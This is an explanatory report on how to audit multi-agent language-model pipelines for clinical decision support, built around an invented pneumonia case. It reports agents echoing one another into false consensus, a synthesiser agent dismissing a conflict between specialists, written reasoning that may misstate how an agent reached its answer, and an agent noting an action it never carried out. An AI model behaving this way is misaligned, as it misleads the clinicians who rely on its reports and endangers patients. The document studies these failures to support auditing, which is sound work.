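# Auditing multi-agent AI systems for clinical decision support

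## What an agent-based clinical pipeline is and what an audit can show

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient while the clinician is still deciding what to do. The oldest kind runs on fixed rules. For example, an alert appears if someone prescribes amoxicillin to a patient whose record shows a penicillin allergy. Later systems learned from data and produced a risk score or a reading of a scan. The viewpoint article *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) describes a newer kind that works through several steps, looking up records or guidelines and checking intermediate results.

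Large language models made agent-based decision support practical. An agent is a language model with a role ("you are a radiologist"), instructions and sometimes tools. Its output goes to other agents or to a person. A pipeline is the whole chain from the patient's data, through the agents, to the recommendation that the clinician sees. Auditing a pipeline means checking it systematically against criteria written down beforehand, and keeping evidence that another person can re-examine. A particular problem for auditors is that the agents read one another's answers, so they can come to agree for reasons that have little to do with the patient.

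### One patient, five agents

This example of a pipeline for suspected pneumonia is invented, including the patient and all the numbers. A 74-year-old man with heart failure arrives in an emergency department after four days of cough and breathlessness. His temperature is 37.9 °C and his oxygen saturation is 91%. A nurse has noted that a week ago he ran out of his diuretic, the tablet that stops fluid from building up. He has a chest X-ray.

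The intake agent reads the record and writes a 150-word summary, which leaves out the diuretic. The radiology agent receives the summary and the X-ray, and reports consolidation (tissue filled with something denser than air) at the base of the right lung, "consistent with pneumonia". The internal-medicine agent receives the summary and the radiology report, but not the image, and diagnoses pneumonia of moderate severity. The infectious-disease agent receives all of this and proposes an antibiotic. Each of these three specialist agents then sees the other two answers and may revise its own, but none does. Finally, the synthesiser agent combines the opinions into one answer and writes the text for the screen: probable pneumonia, start antibiotics, specialist agents in agreement 3 of 3.

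The doctor has perhaps a minute to review the recommendation, which may well be right. But fluid from untreated heart failure can also cloud the base of a lung, and the man may have both conditions. The screen doesn't show her that only one agent had the X-ray, or that the specialists all worked from a summary that left out the missed tablets. An auditor could find both facts in the trace, the stored record of every input, message, tool call, vote and output in one run.

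### How designers arrange the agents

The pneumonia pipeline is a fixed sequence with one round of comments near the end. Researchers have published several other arrangements, and an auditor needs to know which one she is auditing, because errors enter at different points in each. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, ran six systems on the same medical questions. Five of the six cover the main types of arrangement.

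They class *ColaCare* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) as a fixed sequence. The system uses hospital records to predict death or readmission within 30 days. Each doctor agent starts from the output of a separate, conventional prediction model, looks up passages in a medical manual and writes a review. A "meta-agent" merges the reviews into a report. "Sequence" is a slightly loose label, since the doctor agents then accept or dispute the report and the meta-agent can revise it over further rounds. A small neural network calculates the final risk figure from the report and the record data, so an audit of the agents' discussion alone would miss this step.

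*MDAgents* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses a moderator agent to grade each question as low, moderate or high in complexity. A low-complexity question goes to a single primary-care agent, whose first answer stands. A moderate one goes to a team that discusses it until the members agree or the rounds run out. A high-complexity one passes through a series of teams, each of which hands on a written report. This routing saves computing, but it makes the grade a safety decision, because if the moderator mistakes the man's heart failure for a simple chest infection and grades his case as low complexity, no second agent reviews it.

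*MedAgents* (Tang, Zou and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for examination-style questions in which agents review a joint report in a loop. The model first picks the relevant specialties (in most of the tests, five for the question and two for the answer options), then plays each specialist in turn and summarises their analyses in a report. Each specialist votes yes or no on the report and proposes a change if the vote is no. The model then rewrites the report and the vote repeats, up to five times. In Tang and colleagues' description, the voting step takes the report, the specialist's role and the instructions as inputs, but not the original question. All seven specialists can therefore approve a mistake that gets into the report early, because they have only the report to judge it by.

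Multi-Agent Conversation is an open discussion among doctor agents under a supervisor. *Enhancing diagnostic capability with multi-agents conversational large language models* (2025) tested it on 302 cases of rare disease and obtained the best results with four doctor agents. In the version Zhu and colleagues ran, the doctor agents have no specialties. The supervisor reads their debate and decides whether they have reached a consensus. If they haven't, they debate for another round.

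The fifth arrangement is a vote. Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *ReConcile*, devised theirs for commonsense, mathematical and logical problems, and Zhu and colleagues carried it over to medical ones. Each agent gives an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1, then reads what the others gave and may revise, for up to three rounds. The team's answer is the answer *a* with the largest total weight:

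weight(*a*) = sum of *f*(*pᵢ*) over every agent *i* that chose *a*

Here *pᵢ* is the agent's stated confidence and *f* is a function that rescales it. Suppose, with invented weights, that two agents choose pneumonia at 0.5 and 0.3 and one chooses heart failure at 0.9. Heart failure wins, 0.9 to 0.8, even though only one of the three agents chose it. If the least confident agent then reads another agent's answer and moves from 0.3 to 0.5, pneumonia wins, 1.0 to 0.9, although no agent has any new information about the patient.

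All five are research designs that their developers tested on examination questions, written-up cases, archived records or, for ReConcile, problems outside medicine. In all five, agreement can end the discussion (in MDAgents this applies to the moderate cases). A pipeline that keeps going until its agents agree will tend to finish in agreement, so "3 of 3" on a screen partly reflects the stopping rule.

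### What agreement is worth

One reason to use several agents is to divide expertise. Hospitals put hard cases before a team because no single doctor knows enough, and Tang and colleagues argue that giving a model specialist roles draws out medical knowledge that a plain question leaves unused. The other reason is that a later agent may catch an earlier agent's mistake. Some comparisons favour the team. *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis* reports that Multi-Agent Conversation correctly diagnosed 34.11% of rare-disease cases at the first consultation, against 19.65% for GPT-4 alone.

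The benefit of the second check is less clear. When Tang and colleagues added their steps one at a time on examination questions, accuracy rose from 55% to 62% with the separate specialist analyses, to 65% with the summary report and to 67% with the review loop. Assigning specialist roles also does not guarantee the relevant expertise. Zhu and colleagues describe a run in which MedAgents, given a microscope slide of tissue from the cervix, recruited a radiologist, an internist and a surgeon, but no pathologist.

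A second check must also be independent, meaning that one agent's mistake doesn't make the next agent more likely to repeat it. Suppose, for illustration, that a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia before any agent reviews the case, and that each agent is right 80% of the time whether or not the patient has it. One vote for pneumonia multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises the probability to 80%. Three independent votes multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which raises it to 98.5%. But if the second and third agents simply adopt the first agent's reading, their votes add nothing and the probability stays at 80%, even though the doctor still sees "3 of 3".

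Real pipelines presumably fall between those two figures, and several features of the pneumonia pipeline push it towards the lower one. Its specialists share one summary, two of them depend on the third for the X-ray, and each reads the others' answers before settling on its own. If one language model also plays every role, the agents are likely to miss the same things. Wang and colleagues argue that copies of one model reason alike, and Chen and colleagues credit much of ReConcile's performance to its mix of models from different companies. Zhu and colleagues used a single model for all the agents in each team, which allowed a clean comparison between arrangements but removed the diversity on which ReConcile depends. In 98.42% of the cases they audited, at least one agent repeated its initial view when it should have gone back to the evidence. False consensus is agreement that does not come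 from independent checks of the evidence.

### Testing, audit, assurance and certification

People use these four words loosely, and a hospital that asks for one may get another.

Testing a pipeline means running it on cases and counting how often its answer matches the reference standard, which is the answer settled by experts or by the patient's later course. If the pneumonia pipeline matches the reference standard in 420 of 500 cases, it scores 84% (these figures are also invented).

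For an audit, that 84% is one piece of evidence among several. The auditor also wants to know what the developer claimed, what pass mark was set before the test, whether the 500 cases included people with heart failure, and how the pipeline reached its answers, including the correct ones. Zhu and colleagues describe three specialist agents that all chose option E on a cancer question but used incompatible rules for staging lymph nodes. The meta-agent dismissed the conflict as a difference in terminology. No score could reveal this, but with the trace an auditor can find the step at which the conflict disappeared and, over many runs, measure how often this happens.

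Assurance is a judgement based on such evidence. Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards algorithm auditing*, define it as declaring that a system conforms to predetermined standards, practices or regulations. Certification turns the declaration into a formal document, which they note can cover either a system or the engineers who build one. The value of a pipeline's certificate depends on how well it describes the version and use it covers. If the vendor swaps the underlying language model a week later, the certificate no longer describes the pipeline in use.

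Koshiyama and colleagues use "auditing" more broadly, to include repairing the system. A good reason to keep repair separate is that an auditor who redesigns the synthesiser will be checking her own work at the next audit.

### Who can audit

The developer sees more of the pipeline than anyone else, including each agent's instructions, the code that passes messages between agents, the traces and the versions that failed. But it may not see everything, because many pipelines send their requests to a model that another company hosts, as Zhu and colleagues did in their experiments. The developer also has a conflict of interest, because it wants to sell the product and it chooses the test cases and which results to publish.

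Unlike the developer, a hospital has its own patients and staff and a record of what happened to those patients, so it can find out whether the man with the cloudy lung got better on antibiotics or on diuretics. If it bought the pipeline, though, it may see only the inputs and outputs unless the contract gives it the traces. It also has mixed interests. Managers who have paid for a system and promised savings would like it to work, and a frank audit puts a known risk in writing, which can be awkward if the hospital later ends up in court.

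An outside body has the least stake in the product and usually the least access. Koshiyama and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from "process access", where the auditor observes the system only indirectly and works from checklists, to "white-box" access, where the auditor can see every detail. They match the middle levels mainly with external auditors and the white-box level with internal ones, so more independent auditors tend to see less. Their scheme is also designed for a single algorithm with an input and an output. In a pipeline, the messages between agents matter at least as much. An auditor who can submit cases but read only the final recommendation has no good way to tell whether three agents reached the same opinion independently or two of them repeated the third. Outside auditors also have a conflict of interest when the audited company pays them and chooses whom to hire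 next year.

Researchers can have conflicts of interest too. Eight of the fourteen people who worked on the audit by Zhu and colleagues also worked on ColaCare, one of the systems audited. The audit still reported poor results for ColaCare, which contradicted itself between rounds in 47.14% of the relevant cases, compared with 18.53% for the systems overall. Koshiyama and colleagues foresee a new auditing industry, and their affiliations include Holistic AI, a company in that industry.

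### How far this has reached patients

AI agents have moved into clinical practice much less than the volume of research might suggest. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, July 2026), an evidence map of agents for healthcare, found early deployments concentrated in administration. The products it lists answer billing questions, book appointments, draft notes or process requests for an insurer's approval before treatment. Cohere Health, a vendor in that last group, claims to process more than 12 million requests a year.

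Xu and colleagues grade the evidence for each agent from E0, no peer-reviewed evaluation, to E3, a randomised trial or similar study with outcomes that matter to patients. Of the 29 agents in their table, 20 are graded E0 and 9 are graded E1, which covers simulations, benchmark tests and early feasibility work. None reaches E2, which requires a prospective study of the effect on clinical work. The table does not include ColaCare, MDAgents, MedAgents, Multi-Agent Conversation or ReConcile. Its closest match to a consulting team is probably a Microsoft system that combines imaging, pathology, genomic data and notes for meetings where specialists plan cancer treatment. The entry for that system cites a pilot and press material.

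The research literature describes a similar level of independence in such systems. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 300 studies, mostly on medical imaging, in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* and sorted agents into three levels of autonomy. They put multi-agent diagnostic pipelines at the middle level, where a clinician reviews the output before acting on it, and judged that no current system fully reaches the top level.

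The evidence map is a limited guide to late 2026. Its examples are mostly American products from 2025, and much of its information about them comes from the vendors. A hospital could have put a multi-agent diagnostic product into routine use this year without appearing in the map.

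## Setting the claims, hazards, pass marks and logs before testing

Before anyone runs a test case, the auditor writes down what the pipeline is for, how it could harm a patient, what pass marks it must meet and what the software must record while it runs. If the pass mark is left until later, a team that has seen its pipeline score 84% can easily persuade itself that 80% was always the sensible choice. The logging has to be decided early because nobody can recover messages between agents that the software did not save.

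### Intended use

A statement of intended use names the patients, the users, the setting, the permitted outputs and the exclusions. For the pneumonia pipeline it might read like this (invented, like the rest of the example):

- Patients: adults with cough, breathlessness or fever and a chest X-ray from the past 12 hours, including those with heart failure.
- Users: doctors in the emergency department.
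- Setting: one hospital, with its electronic record and its own antibiotic guideline.
- Permitted outputs: a ranked list of diagnoses with the findings for and against each, an antibiotic suggestion, and warnings.
- Exclusions: pregnant patients, people with weakened immune systems and anyone on a ventilator. The pipeline may not place orders or advise sending a patient home.

The words "including those with heart failure" commit the developer to testing on such patients. Omitting that phrase would make the audit easier to pass but the pipeline much less useful, because heart failure is common among older people who arrive breathless. Exclusions need similar care. If the claim excludes pregnant patients but the software doesn't block their cases, the exclusion depends on a busy doctor remembering it.

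The statement also affects how strict the audit should be. In the Coalition for Health AI's *Assurance Reporting Checklist (ARC) for Trustworthy Health AI* (2024), a licensed clinician grades the clinical risk using a table from an international forum of device regulators. For a critical condition, software falls into category IV if its output treats or diagnoses, III if it drives clinical management and II if it only informs management. This gives a vendor a reason to write "informs" to get a lower category. But a screen that reads "start antibiotics" does more than inform, so the clinician should grade the software on what it displays, not on how the vendor describes it.

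A hospital can do all this only for the pipelines it knows it has. According to CHAI (2026), staff in one health system had used approved low-code tools, which need little programming, to build about three agents for every use that had passed formal review.

If a pipeline chooses its own steps, its intended-use statement should also list the acceptable plans. The pneumonia pipeline always runs in the same order, but a design like MDAgents selects which agents to involve in each case. Because such designs have no single correct path, CHAI's *Agentic AI* recommends checking the planned steps against expert review or a set of acceptable plans.

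### Listing the hazards

A hazard is a situation in which the pipeline could contribute to harm. Each listed hazard needs a cause, a severity, a likelihood and a safeguard.

Clinicians can name many of the hazards from experience. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, began their assessment of AI Clinician, a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, by defining four clinical hazards. Going through the process step by step reveals other hazards. *A framework for synthesis of safety justification for digitally enabled healthcare services* uses an emergency department's IT as its case study, starting with departures from intended operation and tracing the harm each could cause. In a pipeline, the auditor can do this at every hand-off, asking, for example, what happens if the intake agent leaves something out, adds something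 false or passes on last year's X-ray report.

CHAI (2026) advises asking clinicians how they would supervise a staff member doing the same task, then considering what an agent could get wrong that a person almost certainly wouldn't. One of its examples is an agent that carries on silently when it should stop and call for help.

Four entries for the pneumonia pipeline, with invented ratings, might look like this:

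| Hazard | Cause | Severity | Likelihood | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1. Doctor treats heart failure as pneumonia | Intake summary omits the missed diuretic | High | Common | Specialists receive medication changes directly from the record |
| H2. Doctor never sees a sign of sepsis | One agent reports it and the synthesiser follows the majority | Very high | Occasional | Software copies every sepsis warning to the screen |
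| H3. Doctor takes "3 of 3" for three separate checks | Agents read one another's answers | High | Common | Screen shows which agents had the X-ray |
| H4. Doctor prescribes a drug to an allergic patient | Infectious-disease agent never receives the allergy list | Very high | Rare | Ordinary rule-based allergy alert, outside the agents |

Before testing, the likelihoods are estimates, and they are easy to get wrong when a system has several agents. Suppose the intake summary omits an important finding in 5% of cases, and that when the summary includes it, each of three specialists independently overlooks it 10% of the time. Each specialist then misses the finding in 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5% of cases. An analyst who assumes these misses are independent would cube that figure and expect all three to miss the finding in 0.3% of cases. The true figure is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10³ = 5.1%, about 17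 times higher, because an omission from the summary causes all three to miss the finding.

The same problem can weaken a safeguard. A "safety agent" that runs on the same language model and reads the same summary does little to prevent H1. The allergy alert in H4 is a better safeguard because it reads the record directly and doesn't depend on any agent's output. The doctor is also a safeguard, but she has about a minute per case, so her presence is a poor reason to lower a severity rating.

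### Fixing the pass marks

A pass mark specifies what the auditor will measure, on which patients, what result is acceptable and what happens if the pipeline falls short. The auditor should link each mark to a numbered hazard or a claimed benefit. For H1, the mark might be that the pipeline recommends unnecessary antibiotics for no more than 5% (again an invented figure) of the heart-failure patients in the test. The test should include enough of these patients to estimate that percentage reliably.

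Published figures are of limited help in choosing a pass mark. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, its 2026 collection of measures for agents, describes its benchmark values as reference points that organisations should calibrate locally. None of the 16 agents in one safety benchmark scored above 60%, but CHAI warns against treating that figure as a target. The best result so far may still be unsafe, so a more useful comparison is how often the department's own doctors get the same kind of case right today.

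The auditor also needs separate limits for the worst hazards, because an overall average can hide them. A pipeline could match the reference standard in 90% of cases and still miss nearly every patient with sepsis, if few of the cases involve sepsis. CHAI also notes that final success can hide risky behaviour along the way, and it lists a measure that counts a task as complete only if the intermediate steps also followed the rules. Under such a rule, a correct diagnosis of pneumonia would still fail if the intake agent had dropped the diuretic, since the same error may harm another patient.

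The auditor and the hospital then date and sign the pass marks. If they later change one for a good reason, the record should include both versions and the reason. If the developer repairs the pipeline after a failure, the auditor should test it on new cases, because the developer may have tuned the repair to the old ones.

### Building the assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It consists of claims, the evidence for each claim, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claim. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* illustrates the structure with the claim that a cash machine must not allow unauthorised access to a bank account.

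The nuclear industry used such documents first. According to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, they then spread to other British industries, including the railways, and the English health service's standards for health IT now include a clinical version. The developer usually has to show that it has understood and dealt with each relevant risk, not just followed a technical standard. This requirement is useful for multi-agent pipelines because few standards fit them.

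The following example illustrates H2 and the claim "a missed sepsis sign is shown to the clinician and not averaged away". Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Suppose a 68-year-old woman (also invented) arrives with a cough. A nurse records a breathing rate of 26 and writes that she "keeps asking where she is". The internal-medicine agent raises possible sepsis based on both signs, but the other two specialist agents overlook them and write "moderate pneumonia". The warning could then disappear if the internal-medicine agent drops it after reading its peers' answers, or if the synthesiser goes with the majority.

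The claim holds only if four narrower claims hold.

1. The sign gets into the pipeline. The evidence comes from test cases in which the auditor plants signs in different parts of the record, then compares the record with what the specialists received.
2. An agent or a fixed rule flags it. A rule can catch a breathing rate of 26, but the nurse's remark needs an agent that can read. The evidence is the share of planted signs that either one flags.
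3. The flag survives the discussion. The software saves each first answer before the agents exchange messages, copies any sepsis flag to a reserved area of the screen and doesn't let the synthesiser edit that area. The evidence is a review of the code, plus test runs in which the other agents argue against the flag.
4. The doctor notices it and understands it. The evidence has to come from doctors using the screen. A flood of false warnings would undermine this claim, so the case also needs a limit on how many there are.

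These claims form a chain, so their success rates multiply. Suppose the sign enters the pipeline in 98% of cases, something flags it in 99% of those, every flag reaches the screen, and the doctor notices 90% of the flags. She then notices the flagged sign in 0.98 × 0.99 × 1.00 × 0.90 = 87% of cases. If the pass mark was 95%, the overall claim fails, even though the software put a flag on the screen in 97% of cases.

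The same diagram can look complete even when the evidence is weak. A developer might support the third claim by citing the instruction "always preserve dissent" in the synthesiser's prompt. That shows what the developer wanted, but language models don't always follow instructions. *Improving safety claims in digital health interventions*, which uses numbered hazard tables as inputs to diagrams of this kind, warns that badly defined evidence leads to false conclusions.

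*Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the safety case, an assurance case about safety, as a document that the developers write. The argument therefore comes from people who want it to succeed. Writing it is still useful because it exposes assumptions. Here, for example, the whole branch depends on a nurse having measured the woman's breathing.

### Published methods an auditor can follow

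*The medical algorithmic audit*, published by Liu, Glocker and colleagues in 2022, is probably the closest to a full procedure for auditing a single model. The auditor considers which errors the model could make in a clinical task, maps the components that might contribute to them and works out their consequences. She then looks for errors by studying failures, comparing groups of patients and testing deliberately difficult inputs. Some of the same researchers applied the audit to a system that detects hip fractures on X-rays and found more errors in patients with abnormal bones. For a multi-agent pipeline, the auditor would have to add the hand-offs between agents to the map.

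CHAI's *Assurance Reporting Checklist* covers more of what surrounds the model, including privacy, staff training, incident reporting and plans for switching off the system. A "reporter" gathers evidence for each question and a reviewer, ideally from outside, judges whether the organisation meets the criterion. The version for pilots has at least 50 questions, and the follow-up for full deployment, from CHAI (2024), adds inclusion and exclusion criteria, "off-label" use and an audit trail open to independent reviewers. The checklist is not a pass-or-fail test. In the 2024 edition, CHAI said it still needed to stress-test the questions in real organisations and did not expect all the standards to be feasible yet. The questions are about the AI as one solution with inputs and outputs, so the pneumonia pipeline could do well on them even if nobody read the messages between its agents.

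CHAI's newer work does address agents, but it acknowledges gaps in its measures. CHAI's *Agentic AI — Unified T&E Framework* sets out measures in a grid of six types of action against six types of risk. All six cells in the agent-to-agent row are labelled "coverage missing". So is every cell in the column for passing context to people and other agents, which includes "silent context truncation", a fair description of what happened to the missed diuretic. CHAI's web version of the grid expands it to ten types of risk, which still include error propagation between agents. Naming these risks is some progress, but an auditor can't set pass marks for them until someone defines the missing measures. CHAI's *Methodology for T&E Framework Development* adds that data on real-world outcomes are scarce, so its literature review emphasises identifying risks over drawing conclusions about performance.

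*Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026) proposes STRAICS, short for Socio-Technical Resilience Assurance for Intelligent Clinical Systems. Auditors would examine four things: the technology, its fit with clinical work, the hospital's ability to learn from problems, and the hospital's ability to cope with changes in regulation and payment. Hospitals would progress through three levels, from checklists and manual checks to continuous monitoring, for which the proposal includes numerical alarm thresholds. Its best idea for the preparation stage is to test whether safeguards work instead of whether they exist. For example, if a hospital's AI safety committee has never detected a fault, a rehearsal with a simulated data failure would show whether the committee can detect one.

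No hospital appears to have tried STRAICS as a whole. Al-Horani and Tadesse illustrate it with a hypothetical sepsis-warning system and leave validation to future research. Their table of failure modes includes changes in the patient population, models that forget what they learned and clinicians who rely too much on the output, but not agents that mislead one another.

An auditor could reasonably take the error map from the medical algorithmic audit, the organisational questions from CHAI and the rehearsals from STRAICS. She would still have to write her own measures for hand-offs and agreement, and those measures require a good trace.

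### What the trace must contain

The developer has to design the trace before testing starts. For each run of the pneumonia pipeline, it should hold:

- the source data as the pipeline received them, with times
- the full prompt each agent received, including its role
- the version of every language model and every piece of software, with settings such as the one that controls randomness
- the passages the agents retrieved, and from which edition of the guideline
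- each agent's first answer, saved before it sees any other agent's
- every later change, with the messages the agent had read by then
- votes, stated confidence and dissent, in the agents' own words
- each tool call, its result and any error
- the text on the screen, and whether the doctor accepted, changed or ignored it, and why.

If the software keeps only the latest version of each agent's opinion, the first answers are lost. An auditor who finds matching diagnoses from three agents then won't know whether they agreed from the start or two of them changed their diagnoses to match the third.

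The doctor's actions also matter for later patients. CHAI's 2026 guidance calls for an authenticated person to approve an agent's output before it enters the health record, and for the agent's additions to be clearly marked. Without that marking, an intake agent that reads the man's record next month could mistake "pneumonia" for a doctor's finding and pass it on as fact.

Some of the tools for this are still in development. NIST, the US government's standards institute, is working on automated checks that run inside an agent workflow and add their results to a machine-readable audit trail. *Understanding AI Standards in Health IT*, a US government page, describes technical standards that could make hand-offs between people and agents traceable, but notes that the rules for identity and delegated authority are still evolving. Until those rules are settled, a trace may show that "the infectious-disease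 agent" queried the allergy list, but not on whose authority.

### Provenance, replay and tamper evidence

Provenance is where a piece of information came from and what has happened to it since. In *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, Alu and Oluwadare (2026) propose a design, which they haven't built, that would record the exact section and version of any guideline behind a recommendation. It would also log every update to the medical library, so an auditor could see what guidance the system had on the day of a recommendation.

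In *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues (2026) created 1,000 synthetic patients, planted a known sex bias in the data and trained two conventional models to predict readmission to hospital. They then used provenance logs to look for the bias. One model had a clear gap of 0.256 between the sexes in how often it correctly identified patients who would be readmitted. The other had a gap of 0.055, which could easily be due to chance. Planting a fault and checking whether the audit finds it is a good method that would suit agents too. But this study used simple models and synthetic patients, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would work on logs of five agents in conversation.

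Replay means running the pipeline again from the stored inputs. An exact repeat is often impossible, because language models usually involve some randomness and the company that hosts a model may withdraw the old version. The auditor can instead run the case 20 times and see how often the answer changes. She can also restart the pipeline partway through. For the man with heart failure, she could give the internal-medicine agent its original messages plus one line about the missed diuretic, and see whether it still diagnoses pneumonia. This works only if the trace includes the tool results, since a live database may now return different results.

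An auditor also needs to know that nobody has edited the trace. A common technique gives each entry a fingerprint that depends on the one before:

*hₙ* = *H*(entry *n*, *hₙ₋₁*)

Here *H* is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code, and *hₙ* is the code for entry *n*. If someone deletes the internal-medicine agent's warning from entry 12, the codes for that entry and every later one no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so the hospital should regularly send the latest one to an outside party. Alu and Oluwadare discuss blockchains, which share the log among many computers, but they note that public ones can be too slow for clinical work and prefer versions restricted to approved members. None of these methods can show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything.

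### The conflict with privacy

A good trace also copies a patient's medical record in detail, and a pipeline with five agents may store parts of it five times. CHAI's pilot checklist includes questions on whether the organisation logs the system's inputs and outputs, and whether the log captures only the data needed. These aims conflict because an auditor rarely knows in advance which details will matter; the note about the diuretic, for example, probably looked unimportant when the nurse wrote it.

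Deleting a patient's data from a tamper-evident log breaks the log's chain of codes. One solution is to keep the clinical text in a separate encrypted store and put only its fingerprint in the chain. The hospital can later destroy the encryption key, which makes the text unreadable but leaves the chain intact. It can then no longer replay that case, so it has to decide how long to keep the keys.

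Free text can still identify a patient after names are removed for an outside audit, but removing too much can spoil the audit. Deleting all dates, for example, would prevent auditors from seeing that a patient ran out of tablets before he became breathless. Shifting all of a patient's dates by the same number of days preserves their order and the gaps between them.

CHAI's 2026 guidance proposes attaching the patient's consent to the data each time one agent passes them to another, so that a later analytics agent declines work the patient never agreed to. An automated auditor that reads traces would presumably need to follow the same rule.

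### Why a complete log is not a full explanation

Even if a trace is complete, genuine and easy to read, the reasoning in it is text the model produced and may not describe the process that led to the answer. For example, the internal-medicine agent might write "fever, cough and consolidation at the right base, therefore pneumonia" when it diagnosed pneumonia mainly because the radiology agent had just used the word.

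Al-Horani and Tadesse cite evidence that explanations added after a model's decision can be misleading, clinically implausible or unstable across similar patients. The evidence concerns methods that score how much each input contributed to a prediction, so it applies to agents' written reasoning only by analogy. Al-Horani and Tadesse favour "reasoning traceability", the ability to reconstruct the path from inputs to recommendation. A trace makes this possible between agents because it shows where each message went and in what order. It does not record what happened inside the language model between reading a message and writing the next one.

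When an agent changes its answer after reading a peer's message, the message may have persuaded it, or it may have answered differently just because it was asked again. To tell which happened, the auditor has to rerun the step many times with the message and many times without it, and compare how often the answer changes.

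## Testing the accuracy, harm and stability of the final recommendation

Once the hospital has signed the pass marks and the logging works, the auditor can run cases through the pipeline and score the text that would reach the doctor. At this stage she treats the five agents as one system and doesn't try to work out which of them caused an error. A score of 84% can mean very different things depending on where the cases came from, who decided the right answers and what else she ran on the same cases.

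### Choosing the cases

Exam questions are the easiest cases to test a pipeline on, because each has one agreed answer and software can mark thousands of them quickly. A pipeline that does badly on them probably lacks basic medical knowledge, but they are much less useful for judging a good pipeline. When Zhu and colleagues gave four single models 100 questions from the American medical licensing exam, three of them scored 93% or 94%, which leaves little room for a team of models to do better. The questions are also public, so a model may have learned the answers in training. Exam questions also supply all the relevant facts and a short list of answers, whereas in the case of the man with heart failure, the pipeline has to find the most important fact in a nurse's note and reach the diagnosis without a list to choose from.

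Questions with images may not test whether an agent uses the images. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) cites earlier studies in which models scored highly on image questions without receiving the images. An auditor can check for this by withholding the X-rays from the radiology agent and seeing whether its score falls.

In a simulated consultation, the pipeline has to ask for the facts. *ClinicalMC* (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turns past records and case reports into simulated hospital stays. One agent plays the patient, another provides test results, and the model under test plays the doctor from triage to discharge. This can reveal that a model never asks about medication. But if the doctor agent orders a test that the original hospital didn't do, it is told that no such examination took place, so a model that investigates more thoroughly than the original doctors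 gains nothing from the extra tests. Hou and colleagues also removed patients who died, which cut the Chinese records from 5,106 to 4,179. A high score would therefore be weak evidence of how well the model handles the patients for whom mistakes matter most. The simulated patients in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) also come from real hospital records, but the researchers acknowledge that these patients remain tailored to predefined scenarios.

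Tests that use past patient records are closer to clinical work. In *PhysicianBench*, Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) adapted 100 tasks from primary-care doctors' written consultations with specialists. They loaded each patient's record, with identifying details removed or altered, into a working copy of a hospital record system. The agent has to search the record, reach a decision, place orders and write notes, using an average of 27 tool calls per task. The best of 12 models, GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% of the tasks in a single attempt. Models released since the spring may do better.

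The kinds of failure found in PhysicianBench will probably stay relevant longer than the scores. In the two models that Liu and colleagues examined most closely, outright wrong conclusions were rare. More often the agent left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Sometimes it wrote the correct action in its note but never placed the order, which a check of the note alone would miss. Two better-known benchmarks, HealthBench (5,000 health conversations scored against doctors' criteria) and MedHELM (a broad set of clinical language tasks), don't test for this because, according to Liu and colleagues, they score written responses and don't involve a record system.

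An auditor who uses her own hospital's records must cut each one off at the moment when the pipeline would have run, because a later entry such as "day 2 of antibiotics" would reveal the answer. Earlier entries can also hint at the answer, because doctors order tests for the disease they already suspect. Archived records cannot show what would have happened if the patient had received different treatment.

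The test closest to real use is a silent one, in which the pipeline receives live cases from the emergency department and stores its recommendations without showing them to the treating doctors. This exposes faults that don't appear in archived data, such as an intake agent finishing its summary 20 minutes before an X-ray arrives. It also gives error rates for the department's actual mix of patients. A silent test can't show how doctors would respond to the recommendations on screen, and the auditor may wait weeks to learn what each patient had. She also needs to agree beforehand on what happens when the pipeline flags sepsis and the doctor seems to have missed it. Somebody should tell the doctor, even though the case can then no longer be used in the test.

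### Setting the right answer when experts disagree

For the man with the cloudy lung, "the right answer" could mean what he actually had, or what a careful doctor should have recommended with the information available in the first hour. The auditor should score the diagnosis against the first and the treatment advice against the second, because a sensible antibiotic recommendation doesn't become a mistake when a test comes back negative two days later. What he actually had can also remain uncertain. If he improved after receiving both antibiotics and diuretics, nobody can be sure which helped.

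To judge treatment advice, Wu and colleagues rebuilt 100 written consultations from ten specialties and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists in the field, rated each action without seeing one another's ratings. On their scale of 1 to 9, 7 or more means the doctor should take the action, 3 or less means she shouldn't, and anything in between is uncertain. For clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions, the three ratings fell within two points of one another 95.5% of the time.

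Some of that agreement comes from how the cases were chosen. A case entered the test only if every specialist who reviewed it approved both the case and its recommendations, so the most disputed cases were probably left out. A hospital can't leave them out, because it wants help with patients who might have pneumonia, heart failure or both.

For the pneumonia pipeline, two emergency doctors and a radiologist could review each record separately, without seeing the pipeline's answer, because seeing "3 of 3" first would sway some of them. Their form should allow "both" and "cannot tell". Where they still disagree after discussion, the auditor should record the disagreement and report two scores, one for all cases and one for the cases on which the experts agreed. A majority vote would make the answer key simpler, but it would count the pipeline as wrong whenever it matched the outvoted expert's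 answer.

Answer keys also contain ordinary mistakes. Senior clinicians checked 4,000 of the ClinicalMC cases, and 6.7% failed on at least one point, such as the diagnosis or the treatment plan. Hou and colleagues corrected those cases. If the 2,804 English cases that the clinicians didn't check have the same failure rate, about 190 of them still contain a fault.

### Scoring severity and omissions

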